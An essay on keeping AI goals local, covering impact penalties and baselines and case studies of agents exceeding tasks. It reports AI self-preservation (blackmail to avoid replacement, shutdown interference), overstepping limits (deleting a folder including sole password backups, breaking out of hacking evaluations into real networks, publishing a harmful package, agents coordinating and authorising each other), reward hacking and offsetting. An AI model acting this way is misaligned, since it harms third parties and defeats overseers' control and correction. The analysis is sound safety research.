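One solution is to give the wider knowledge to a separate system that can't plan. Yudkowsky's principles allow the part of a system that answers safety questions to look farther ahead than the part that makes plans, as long as the answers don't guide the search for a plan. In the codebase, a separate monitor could read security reports and warn a person that a library looks suspicious. The person would decide whether to remove the library or contact its maintainer. The agent that edits the code would know only which libraries it may use.

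Keeping a capable system ignorant may be difficult, though. Cohen and colleagues note that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that an outside world exists even if it never observed it directly. Language models learn about that world from their training text, which describes landlords, power stations and people who maintain software. Disconnecting such a model from the internet does not remove what it has learned.

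## Penalties for changing the outside world

Sealed rooms and selective ignorance try to keep the outside world out of an AI system's calculations. Designers can also do the opposite and make the goal mention the rest of the world. An impact penalty is a term in the objective that lowers the score for changes elsewhere. It gives the controller a reason to leave the neighbours' lights on, which a purely local goal doesn't. The general form is

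score = task score − weight × deviation from a baseline

The baseline is a state of the world used for comparison, and the deviation is how far the world has moved from it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain the weight with two examples in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, because breaking it saves only a moment, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. The weight should therefore be high enough that the penalty for breaking the vase exceeds the small gain in speed, but low enough that the penalty for breaking eggs doesn't exceed the reward for making the omelette.

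Penalising changes to the outside world is an odd remedy for a small goal that gives an agent reason to act far away, because it replaces that goal with one as wide as the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggest that the penalty could cover deviations in the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the rotation speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter. By Shimi's measure of locality, the ball of space that must be inspected to check the goal grows from the size of a room to one that reaches Jupiter. The agent is no longer indifferent to these places, and whether it leaves them alone depends on exactly what the penalty compares.

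### Three ways to measure a change

Every action moves atoms everywhere, so counting physical differences is useless. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe each possible world by a list V of millions or billions of varied facts. The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any list:

R = max over V of |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

The agent then maximises *u* − μR, where *u* is its task score and μ is the weight on the penalty R. The facts don't have to matter in themselves, because the hope is that no system could gain much power without changing some of them. Because the penalty uses probabilities, it also leaves out effects that nobody could foresee. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then decides a very close election. This counts as low impact because the AI couldn't have predicted it.

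Armstrong and Levinstein want the penalty to have no upper limit, but a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. If one list is certain while the AI is off, an AI that is certain to change a single fact on it already gets R = 1, and remaking the planet can't raise it further. They mention that softer versions of the formula could also work.

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness in a simpler measure, which penalises the agent for making the baseline state hard to reach again. In their gridworld, a small simulated grid, an agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route jams the box in a corner permanently. A slightly longer one leaves the box movable, but the agent ends up on the wrong side of it and can't restore the original arrangement exactly. Both routes therefore carried the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one.

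Their alternative, relative reachability, fixed this. Let R(*x*; *y*) be how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*, from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediate. If *s*_t is the current state, *s*′ is the baseline and |S| is the number of possible states, the deviation is

*d* = (1/|S|) × Σ_s max(R(*s*′; *s*) − R(*s*_t; *s*), 0)

The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all possible states. Once the box is jammed in the corner, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else. The penalty for jamming it there is therefore larger than for taking the longer route, and the agent took the longer route.

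Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions alongside its real one. Let Q_i(*s*, *a*) be the most reward of type *i* that the agent could still collect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. Then

penalty = Σ_i |Q_i(*s*, *a*) − Q_i(*s*, ∅)|

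R_AUP = R − λ × penalty / Σ_i Q_i(*s*, ∅)

The extra rewards can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also preserve whatever its designers really wanted. In the gridworlds, five random reward functions were enough. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) needed only one in much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects.

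If the penalty weight λ is too high, the agent doesn't do its task at all. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue none of its extra goals. Finishing therefore scored 1 − λ, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

### Rescued sushi and a broken vase

Many changes in the world have nothing to do with the agent. How the agent responds to them depends mostly on the baseline, the state that the penalty compares the world to. The obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent started, works badly.

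Krakovna and colleagues tested this choice in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there equally fast with or without knocking the dish off the belt. If half of all possible states contain an uneaten dish, the agent can no longer reach any of them once the person eats it. The deviation then rises by 0.5 (ignoring how long each state takes to reach), even if the agent never touched the dish. Taking the dish off the belt keeps many of those states reachable. With this baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility removed the dish before the person could eat it.

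A coding agent could behave similarly. If it were penalized for every difference from Monday's codebase, it would have a reason to block its colleagues' changes on Tuesday.

That reason disappears if the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, because the person would still have eaten the sushi. For a related penalty, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proves that in a world without chance events, an agent with no task reward can't score higher than it would by following the baseline. But this baseline causes a problem when the task is to change what would otherwise happen.

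In another gridworld, a vase is heading for the end of a belt, where it will break. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the vase would have broken at step 3, and the agent loses 2 points for each step in which the vase is intact when it would otherwise have been broken. If the agent leaves the rescued vase alone, it loses 34 points over the remaining 17 steps and ends with 16. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks four steps later, it loses 8 points and ends with 42. Agents with this baseline did rescue the vase, collect the reward and put it back, which researchers call offsetting. Some versions of relative reachability avoided this by ignoring how long each state takes to reach. Under those versions, rescuing the vase brings no penalty, because the agent can always put it back and so has lost no options.

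A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, because the baseline then includes the intact vase. Turner and colleagues tested all three baselines. They also tried a penalty that counts only losses of ability, in a world where the agent will soon be switched off unless it disables the switch.

| Version of attainable utility preservation | Blocks a pallet on its way to a person | Puts the vase back | Disables the off-switch |
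|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the starting state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compared with never acting | No | Yes | No |
| Compared with doing nothing for one step | No | No | No |
| The same, counting only losses | No | No | Yes |

An agent that disables its off switch can achieve more because it stays on. Penalizing only decreases in what the agent can achieve therefore doesn't discourage it from disabling the switch, but penalizing any change does.

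The one-step comparison looks best here, but it has trouble with delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling when the next comparison begins, so the agent isn't penalized when it breaks. Researchers handle this by predicting what would follow from each action if the agent did nothing afterwards. Vika (2020), the name under which Krakovna posts online, found in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that this isn't enough. For example, a car may have to accelerate to reach its destination, and will then hit a pedestrian at a red light unless it brakes. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. By the time it reaches the light, the collision is the default, so braking doesn't offset the earlier penalty.

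Vika proposes returning to the baseline in which the agent never acted, and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. If the agent earns a point for every step at which the vase is intact, breaking it again loses points. The goal of keeping a room at 21 °C already works this way, because a controller that let the room go cold again would lose points for every later hour. An agent that earns its whole reward from one successful test run could restore the bug afterwards without losing any reward.

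### A storm on the way

Suppose a storm is certain to bring down the power line 40 km away tonight. If the controller does nothing, the room has a 50% chance of staying warm. A battery raises the chance to 95%. Paying a crew to brace the pylon raises it to 99% and also keeps the power on for 3,000 households. The table uses invented deviations, on a scale where a change to the whole district's power supply counts as 1.

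| Penalty | Do nothing | Battery | Pylon | What the controller chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All changes since the evening began | 1 | 1.01 | 0.1 | Pylon at every weight |
| Coarse-grained, compared with the AI being off | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | Pylon below a weight of 0.04, battery up to 45, then nothing |
| Relative reachability, compared with never acting | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | Pylon below 0.44, battery up to 45, then nothing |
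| Attainable utility, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Pylon below 0.4, battery up to 0.9, then nothing |

Each switch happens where two plans score equally. For the coarse-grained penalty, that is at μ of about 0.04, where 0.99 − μ equals 0.95 − 0.01μ.

If the baseline is the starting state, the blackout counts as a change, so the penalty gives the controller a new reason to act on the grid. It would brace the pylon even if nobody cared about the room. Even if the battery were slightly safer than bracing the pylon, at 99.9%, the controller would switch to bracing the pylon once the penalty's weight passed about 0.01.

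The coarse-grained penalty discourages bracing the pylon because doing so would prevent a blackout in 3,000 households, and the penalty counts preventing a blackout as a change just as much as causing one. Relative reachability counts only lost possibilities, so it penalizes the controller for altering the pylon but not for preventing the blackout. Relative reachability therefore needs a weight about eleven times higher to keep the controller away from the grid.

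The attainable utility figures assume that the controller runs on mains electricity and would shut down in a blackout. Both plans keep it running and able to pursue its other goals, so it incurs a large penalty for either one, and local defence has little advantage over distant action. The penalty may also leave out effects on the households entirely. In a comment beneath Vika's post, Turner wrote that vases broken on the other side of the planet would never show up in the agent's calculations. This is a serious gap if the penalty is meant to protect distant places, though Turner saw preventing catastrophic power-seeking as the more important use of impact penalties.

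Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This works well with their penalty in the table, because the controller's first useful action is to fit a battery. But if no battery were available, the controller would do nothing until the weight fell to 0.49, and would then go to the pylon. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers might lower the weight through a million harmless settings and then find that the agent goes from inaction to dangerous behaviour at the next.

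An agent that compares the world with its own absence also has no reason to stop an asteroid, and the penalty may prevent it from doing so when asked. Armstrong and Levinstein's solution uses two AIs to aim a laser. Each supplies one coordinate and calculates its own impact as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss anyway. *Low impact*, an online reference entry, describes how similar reasoning can go wrong. If each of two agents would take over the task whenever the other stopped, both can calculate that their own work makes no difference, even though together they have a huge effect.

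### Holding the universe still

Yudkowsky warned that a system told to minimise its impact might freeze the whole universe in whatever state counts as the least impact, or cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient dies so that the cure changes less. *Low impact* gives a more detailed version, in which an AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside its patients' bodies as it would have been if the AI had done nothing. The entry also raises the opposite problem for chaotic systems such as the weather. If any action will eventually move every air molecule, the agent may treat the damage as already done and steer a storm anywhere.

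The agent would have reason to freeze the universe only if the machinery for doing so carried a smaller penalty than the disturbances it prevented. A good measure of impact should count a fleet of spacecraft as an enormous change. But a powerful agent would search for plans that score well, and a single gap in the measure could let it freeze the universe at a small penalty.

Yudkowsky proposed limiting the problem by capping the penalty, even for destroying everything. Suppose a task is worth one point and the agent sees a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a deviation of a trillion units. If the penalty is one point per unit with no cap, the expected penalty is 1,000 points, so the agent would put all its effort into reducing that chance. With a cap of 2 points, the expected penalty is two billionths of a point.

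Armstrong and Levinstein prefer to limit the task score and leave the penalty unlimited, so that no success could outweigh a vast impact. A ceiling on the penalty can achieve this too if it is higher than the value of the task. If the task is worth at most 1 and the ceiling is 2, a plan that reaches the ceiling scores at most −1, which is worse than doing nothing. But once the agent can't avoid reaching the ceiling, further damage adds no penalty.

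### From gridworlds to office software

The exact version of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge is impractical beyond gridworlds. A coding agent's world includes every file on its server, so researchers who work with language models have kept some parts of the older methods and replaced others.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that attainable utility preservation requires calculating the best result for every extra goal, offers no principled way to choose λ and guarantees nothing about how often violations occur. They keep the penalty's form but replace the extra goals with ratings from other models. The weight rises after a violation and falls otherwise:

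λ_next = λ + η × (violation − target rate)

Here η sets how fast the weight changes. In a text adventure game, an agent without the penalty had an ethical violation rate of 21.5%. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. With a target of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the reward didn't fall.

These results support the penalty's form, but the method keeps much less of the original idea. The baseline was the available action with the fewest violations, and the other models rated qualities such as honesty and fairness. Turner's gridworld agents avoided damage without being told what counted as damage, whereas here somebody has to recognise a violation before the weight can adjust. Overman and Bayati also note that controlling an average rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

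Other work penalises or scores particular actions. *RLVP* (2026) reports that a training penalty for checkable destructive actions cut them to a sixth of their level when the agent was trained on results alone, and the agent issued more productive commands. So a penalty doesn't have to make an agent passive, as a high λ did in the gridworlds. *POLAR* (2026) scores an agent's use of a tool by whether another tool could undo it, and gives zero to anything that is irreversible or has effects outside the system. This score is similar to reachability but easier to compute, though someone must first record which tools undo which.

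*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends attainable utility preservation and ranks low impact above the task, so no task reward can justify a bigger impact. If even the smallest change counted as impact, the controller in the storm would not install the battery. OpenAI uses a written rule instead of a formula. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it expects agents to fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects", which leaves the trade-off to the model's judgement.

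*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) drops the baseline. It counts as a side effect any change the agent makes that the user didn't authorise, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the request was to cancel one. A blackout or a colleague's edit doesn't count, because the agent didn't cause it, so this definition gives the agent no reason to prevent or undo either. The researchers gave 11 language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs overall, with rates from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The rate was about 9% when the item to be changed stood alone, but over 20% when it belonged to a series or had related records in other tools.

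The definition doesn't measure how serious a change is, and someone has to write down the permitted changes for every task. It also depends on a clear request. When the request was clear, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. When the instructions could refer to more than one item, the models should have asked which one the user meant, but in 38.8% of those runs they changed something first. Penalties may not fix this, since an agent can learn what to avoid without learning to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compared several ways of training agents on examples of what not to do, and none of the agents learned to ask which contact the user meant.

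## Do AI systems given local tasks stay within them?

An agent can go beyond its task by mistake, as when it changes the wrong meeting because it didn't ask, but it could also do so because it has a larger goal. Developers train a language model on a huge number of tasks and reinforce whatever scores well. Because they don't set its goal directly, the way an engineer sets a thermostat to 21 °C, they then have to work out from its behaviour what it has learned to aim for.

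### One codebase or all codebases

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argued that this kind of training may produce broadly scoped goals, which apply over long periods, large scales or many kinds of task. A model trained on many tasks does better if it learns concepts that carry over between them, and its goals may come to be defined in terms of those concepts. Developers will want to use the model for longer and larger tasks than any in its training, and its goals may become broader as the tasks do.

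Suppose a coding agent trains on a thousand codebases, one at a time. The goals "make this codebase pass its tests" and "make codebases pass their tests" earn the same reward, because the agent never has to choose between two codebases. They lead to different behavior only after training. An agent that wants codebases in general to work has a reason to protect a library that thousands of projects use, while an agent that cares about only one codebase can save a copy of it and ignore the others.

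People are a rough precedent. Our ancestors competed for status in small groups, and some people today seek it from hundreds of millions of strangers.

A general concept doesn't have to produce a broad goal, which weakens the argument. The concept "do what this user asked, then stop" also carries over from task to task, but a model that learned it would have a new local goal each time. Which concept a model learns probably depends on details of its training, so the argument is a reason to look for broad goals but doesn't show that they are likely.

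In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examined goals that extend over long periods. An episode is the stretch of training over which a model's results count towards its score. If each episode lasts an hour, a model that spends ten minutes on something that only helps next week will score slightly worse, and training will tend to remove the habit. But a model that wants the codebase to work next year can still spend the whole hour making the tests pass. Since that goal doesn't lower its score, training won't tend to remove it.

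Carlsmith worries most about scheming, in which a model understands that it is in training and performs well in order to gain power later. Many goals could motivate this if they extend beyond the training episode. Such a goal could arise on its own before the model knows about its training. Training could also create it, because a scheming model tries hard to score well. Developers could try to remove these goals by offering the model chances to give up reward now for some later gain and penalising it when it accepts, but a good schemer would decline. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers used 2023 methods to train goal-directed systems capable of it.

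The argument that AI systems will stay within their tasks is that training rewards only finishing them. A coding agent gets no credit for what happens to the code next year, and extra work takes time away from passing the tests. Turner argued that reward strengthens the habits that led to high scores. A habit of stopping when the tests pass leads to scores just as high as a lasting concern for codebases does. Language models also take most of their goals from their instructions, which change between conversations.

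I find this fairly persuasive as an argument against goals that outlast the task, but it offers much less protection than it seems to. If training rewards finishing by whatever means, it also rewards acting far away whenever that helps the agent finish. MONA, a method that shortens the training horizon, tries to remove part of this reward. The two views therefore predict different behaviour outside the task. An agent that only wants to finish should act elsewhere when it is stuck or when someone is about to stop it, while one with a broader goal might also act where its own task gains nothing.

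### Tidying up a folder

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files in a folder it had been asked to clean up. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one was an old backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live service. A careful agent would have deleted the rubbish and asked about the rest.

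One study built 500 scenarios in which an agent could finish an ordinary task without exceeding its permissions, and ran them about 7,500 times. The tests covered four coding products, and three of the models ran inside all four. A run counted as overeager if the agent did something unauthorised that changed the system or read sensitive files. The average rate of overeager runs was 10.8%.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
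|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 was about 25 times as likely to overstep inside Claude Code as inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues. No two models differed by that much inside the same product. Any goals Sonnet 4.6 got from training were the same in every product, so the software around a model can affect how often it oversteps more than the choice of model does.

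The researchers also ran Claude Code on a smaller set of 76 scenarios, with and without a passage in the instructions that spelled out what the user had authorised. Removing the passage raised the overeager rate from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6, and from zero to 17.1% for GLM-4.6. In the full benchmark, where several other features of the scenarios varied at the same time, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Clearer permission therefore helps, but one should expect it to lower the overeager rate by at most 17 points.

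These rates don't measure how often ordinary users lose files. Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a reckless agent would do more damage than a careful one, and they ran the products with permission checks switched off. A person who reviewed 50 of the runs found that only 76% of those flagged by the automatic rules were overeager, although all the false alarms came from one kind of scenario. *SNARE* (2026) goes further by adapting its scenarios to draw the behaviour out, with 10,000 runs across 20 combinations of product and model. This method is good for finding failures but poor for estimating how often they happen in everyday use.

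A single rate also mixes trivial and serious acts. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore gives separate grades for how far an agent went beyond what a reasonable user would think they had authorised and for how harmful and reversible the extra actions were. Reformatting a second file and deleting the only copy of a password both exceed a request to fix one file, but only the reformatting is easy to undo.

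Nothing threatened the agents in the folder test, and deleting the passwords gained them nothing they could use. They seem to have misread their permission, taking "clean up" to cover everything they found. Some other scenarios tested whether an agent deploying software would collect passwords and keys, which looks more like seeking the means to a goal.

Figures from real use are much lower, but they have a different denominator. The system card Anthropic released with Claude Mythos 5.1 reports one kind of overreach in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* identifies this as launching further agents with their permission checks disabled. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them during a task. If every completion carried a 0.01% risk, about 2% of tasks with 200 completions would include such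 an act. The true rate per task could be far lower, since the figure is an upper limit and the acts may cluster in a few tasks.

Anthropic concluded that these acts were attempts to complete the user's task and found no sign of an independent goal, as the contrary case predicts. The model was still not harmless. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files elsewhere, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity. Anthropic had also reported in June 2026 that an earlier version, Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

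### A successor with the same goal

None of those agents faced anyone who wanted to stop them. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, set up a situation in which someone did. It tested 16 models from several developers, each given a harmless business goal, such as promoting American industry, and acting as an email agent at a fictional company.

In the best-known scenario, the company changed direction, and the agent learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon. It also learned from other emails that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive over the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

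The study tested the two threats separately. When the company neither changed direction nor planned to replace the agent, the highest blackmail rate was 3%. When the company changed direction but kept the agent, every model tested sometimes leaked confidential documents to a competitor. When the company planned a replacement that would pursue the same goal as the agent, many models still blackmailed the executive or leaked documents at high rates.

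A local goal explains the leaks, since the company's new direction threatened the result the agent had to bring about, but it doesn't explain why the models resisted being replaced by a successor with the same goal. The successor would have done the job just as well. Either these models valued their own continued operation, or they weren't working out what would help the goal.

I think the second possibility is quite likely. Language models are trained on many stories in which a machine fights its replacement, and emails containing a deadline and a convenient secret read like the start of one. The researchers had also removed most of the harmless ways to respond. They did check whether the models thought the situation was fake. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test.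 This is evidence against the idea that the model was only playing along, though what a model writes about its own beliefs may not be accurate.

The models often wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong and then went ahead, so they had not misunderstood what they were permitted to do. But these models date from the first half of 2025, and the study showed what they could do when left with few other options. It did not estimate how often such situations arise.

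### Three more maths problems

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested a much plainer threat. It gave a model a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for another problem, leaving the series unfinished. The model had enough access to the computer to prevent the shutdown.

In May 2025, Palisade ran each model 100 times with an instruction to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's codex-mini interfered in 12 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Without the instruction, Claude interfered in 3 runs and Gemini in 9.

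*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, suggests that the model interfered with the shutdown because its instructions were ambiguous, not because it wanted to survive. It had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, interference by Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini fell to zero. They also asked Gemini to shut itself down when it had no unfinished task, and it always did, though a model that wanted to survive should have resisted then too.

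Palisade's fuller paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), covered 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. It confirmed that the wording of instructions matters a lot, but it also found that some models interfered with shutdown despite an explicit instruction not to, in one case 97% of the time. Models obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the text in which developers set the rules for a model. If models interfered only because their instructions were ambiguous, putting the same words in the more authoritative system prompt should have made them obey more often.

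The reply therefore explains much of the result for the models it covered, and less of it for some others. Where the explanation holds, the agent met a threat to its task and misjudged what it was allowed to do about it. This is only partly reassuring to someone who wants an off switch, because the owner has to remember to tell the agent that shutting down takes priority over the maths. A landlord who turns off the heating, for example, won't usually have told the controller beforehand that this takes priority over maintaining 21 °C.

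### A rejected code change

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing graphs, with about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteer maintainers require a person who understands the code to take part in submitting any new code. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change, and the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed it. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then looked into his work and personal life and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The agent later apologised and kept submitting changes to other projects.

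The anonymous operator afterwards described the agent's job as finding and fixing bugs in scientific software. On that description, the case looks like a clear example of a local goal leading an agent to act beyond its task. The agent tried to change some code, a person with authority over the code refused, and the agent put public pressure on them.

The details fit less well. The operator denied having ordered the article or read it before publication. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. Good evidence supports the first possibility, including 59 continuous hours of activity and long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched them. But no one outside has seen the agent's full records, and The Decoder's *The operator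 behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* relies on Shambaugh's posts, so it doesn't independently settle the matter.

Even if the agent acted alone, its goal of getting code into matplotlib may not have been what led it to write the article. The operator published the agent's personality file, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and told it to push back and not to stand down. An agent playing this character, with many angry posts by rejected programmers in its training data, could produce a similar post without expecting it to help. The article was a hopeless way to get code into matplotlib. It provoked the kind of response that makes distant action not worthwhile, and the agent's account soon became inactive.

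Attacks like this could work better on someone else, though. About a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder.

The agent met an obstacle, but it correctly understood that it had permission to publish. The operator had told it to write a blog and to respond to comments on its code without asking first. The only rules against what it did were a line in the personality file telling it not to be unpleasant and another against leaking private information. Its permission was broad enough to cover nearly anything, so the agent could hardly exceed it.

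### When the task cannot be done

The most serious cases come from tests of hacking ability. In OpenAI's ExploitGym test, an agent must use one particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string. The target region is tiny, because success depends on a short piece of text. Yet in July 2026, agents working on these tasks left their test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

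OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an unusually clear reason why agents might go beyond a local task. The company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. The agents were in much the same position as a controller that must keep a room warm no matter what and has only extraordinary plans left when the ordinary ones fail.

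OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them set up a way to exchange messages and about 700 of those joined the attack. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

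Some agents worked out the secret string within hours, without using the intended flaw. They carried on for days because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the later effort could not have raised their scores. The agents broke into another company's servers in case a correct answer wasn't enough, much as Bostrom's agent recounts its ten paperclips in case it has miscounted.

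OpenAI describes the search for solutions as the main cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked. On either account, the agents sought information and access to help with a small task.

The agents understood that their instructions permitted only one route to the string. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning but continued because it might lead to a solution. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active in the shared messages while the attack was growing soon took part.

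Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs and would produce information only for the other agents. An agent that cared only about its own string had no reason to do this, so their volunteering is some evidence that they had a goal broader than the task.

There are at least two other explanations. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate on shared tasks, and the habit may have spread to situations where nobody wanted it. Many volunteers also had little to lose, since they were running out of time or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Agents adopted goals from each other surprisingly easily. One agent stopped because the attack would harm real systems, then resumed when another agent, which had no authority to do so, gave it permission.

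OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved in the incident, and found that complicated cheating had become more common as the run went on. Training had reinforced some of it. Nobody needed to give the model a lasting interest in other companies' servers, because it had learned that looking beyond the task was a good way to finish it. Rewarding an agent only for finishing its task therefore didn't keep it within that task.

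The conditions were extreme, since OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards, the task itself was to break into software, and some agents ran for days. In later tests, the model's tendency to compromise the systems around it fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its public products. The independent findings are also somewhat uncertain, because the investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model.

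OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six, or about one in 23,500, it had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In this case, the instructions wrongly stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, when a setup mistake had left the connection open.

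In four runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It eventually recognised in every run that the company was real, but this never made it stop. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, but stopped when it realised that the system had nothing to do with the exercise.

Mythos 5 provides the clearest example of a small goal leading an AI system to act far away, one step at a time. To reach its target, it decided to publish a harmful software package in a public archive. That required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, which cost money. Mythos 5 tried several ways to get the money and failed. It then found a free email service that didn't require a phone number and published the package. Fifteen real computers ran it in about an hour.

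Claude had noted early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and found no model pursuing a goal of its own. That seems fair for the early part of each run, when Claude misunderstood what it was allowed to do because Anthropic had described its permission wrongly. It is less convincing for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in this conclusion, although it was arranging an outside review by METR. In August, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* that the UK's AI Security Institute had also observed deceptive and harmful actions by both companies' models in its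 own tests.

In both companies' incidents, the agents were looking for ways to finish their assigned tasks. No one was trying to switch them off, and the closest thing to a threat was a scorer that might reject their answers.

### Minsky's machine

Russell and Norvig write in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The program's goal is small, since a proof is just a piece of text, but there was no way to know how much computation it would take to find one.

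Whether such a machine would have a use for the whole Earth depends on how hard the proof is to find. If the computers people gave it were enough, it would have little to gain from seizing more.

Once an agent asked to prove a theorem had a proof, it would have less reason to doubt its success than an agent that counts paperclips. It could write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and a second checking program could rule out most faults in the first checker with little computation. Goals whose answers are easy to verify should therefore give an agent less reason to keep gathering resources after it has succeeded.

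Minsky's argument concerns a program whose only goal is to find a proof and which has no limit on what it may use. A system that found a proof under a mathematician's guidance, with a limited number of computers, wouldn't refute it.

That program is dangerous while it is still searching for the proof, because more computers might help. If the statement were false, the program would have an impossible task, as the ExploitGym agents did, and strong reason to look elsewhere for a way to complete it.
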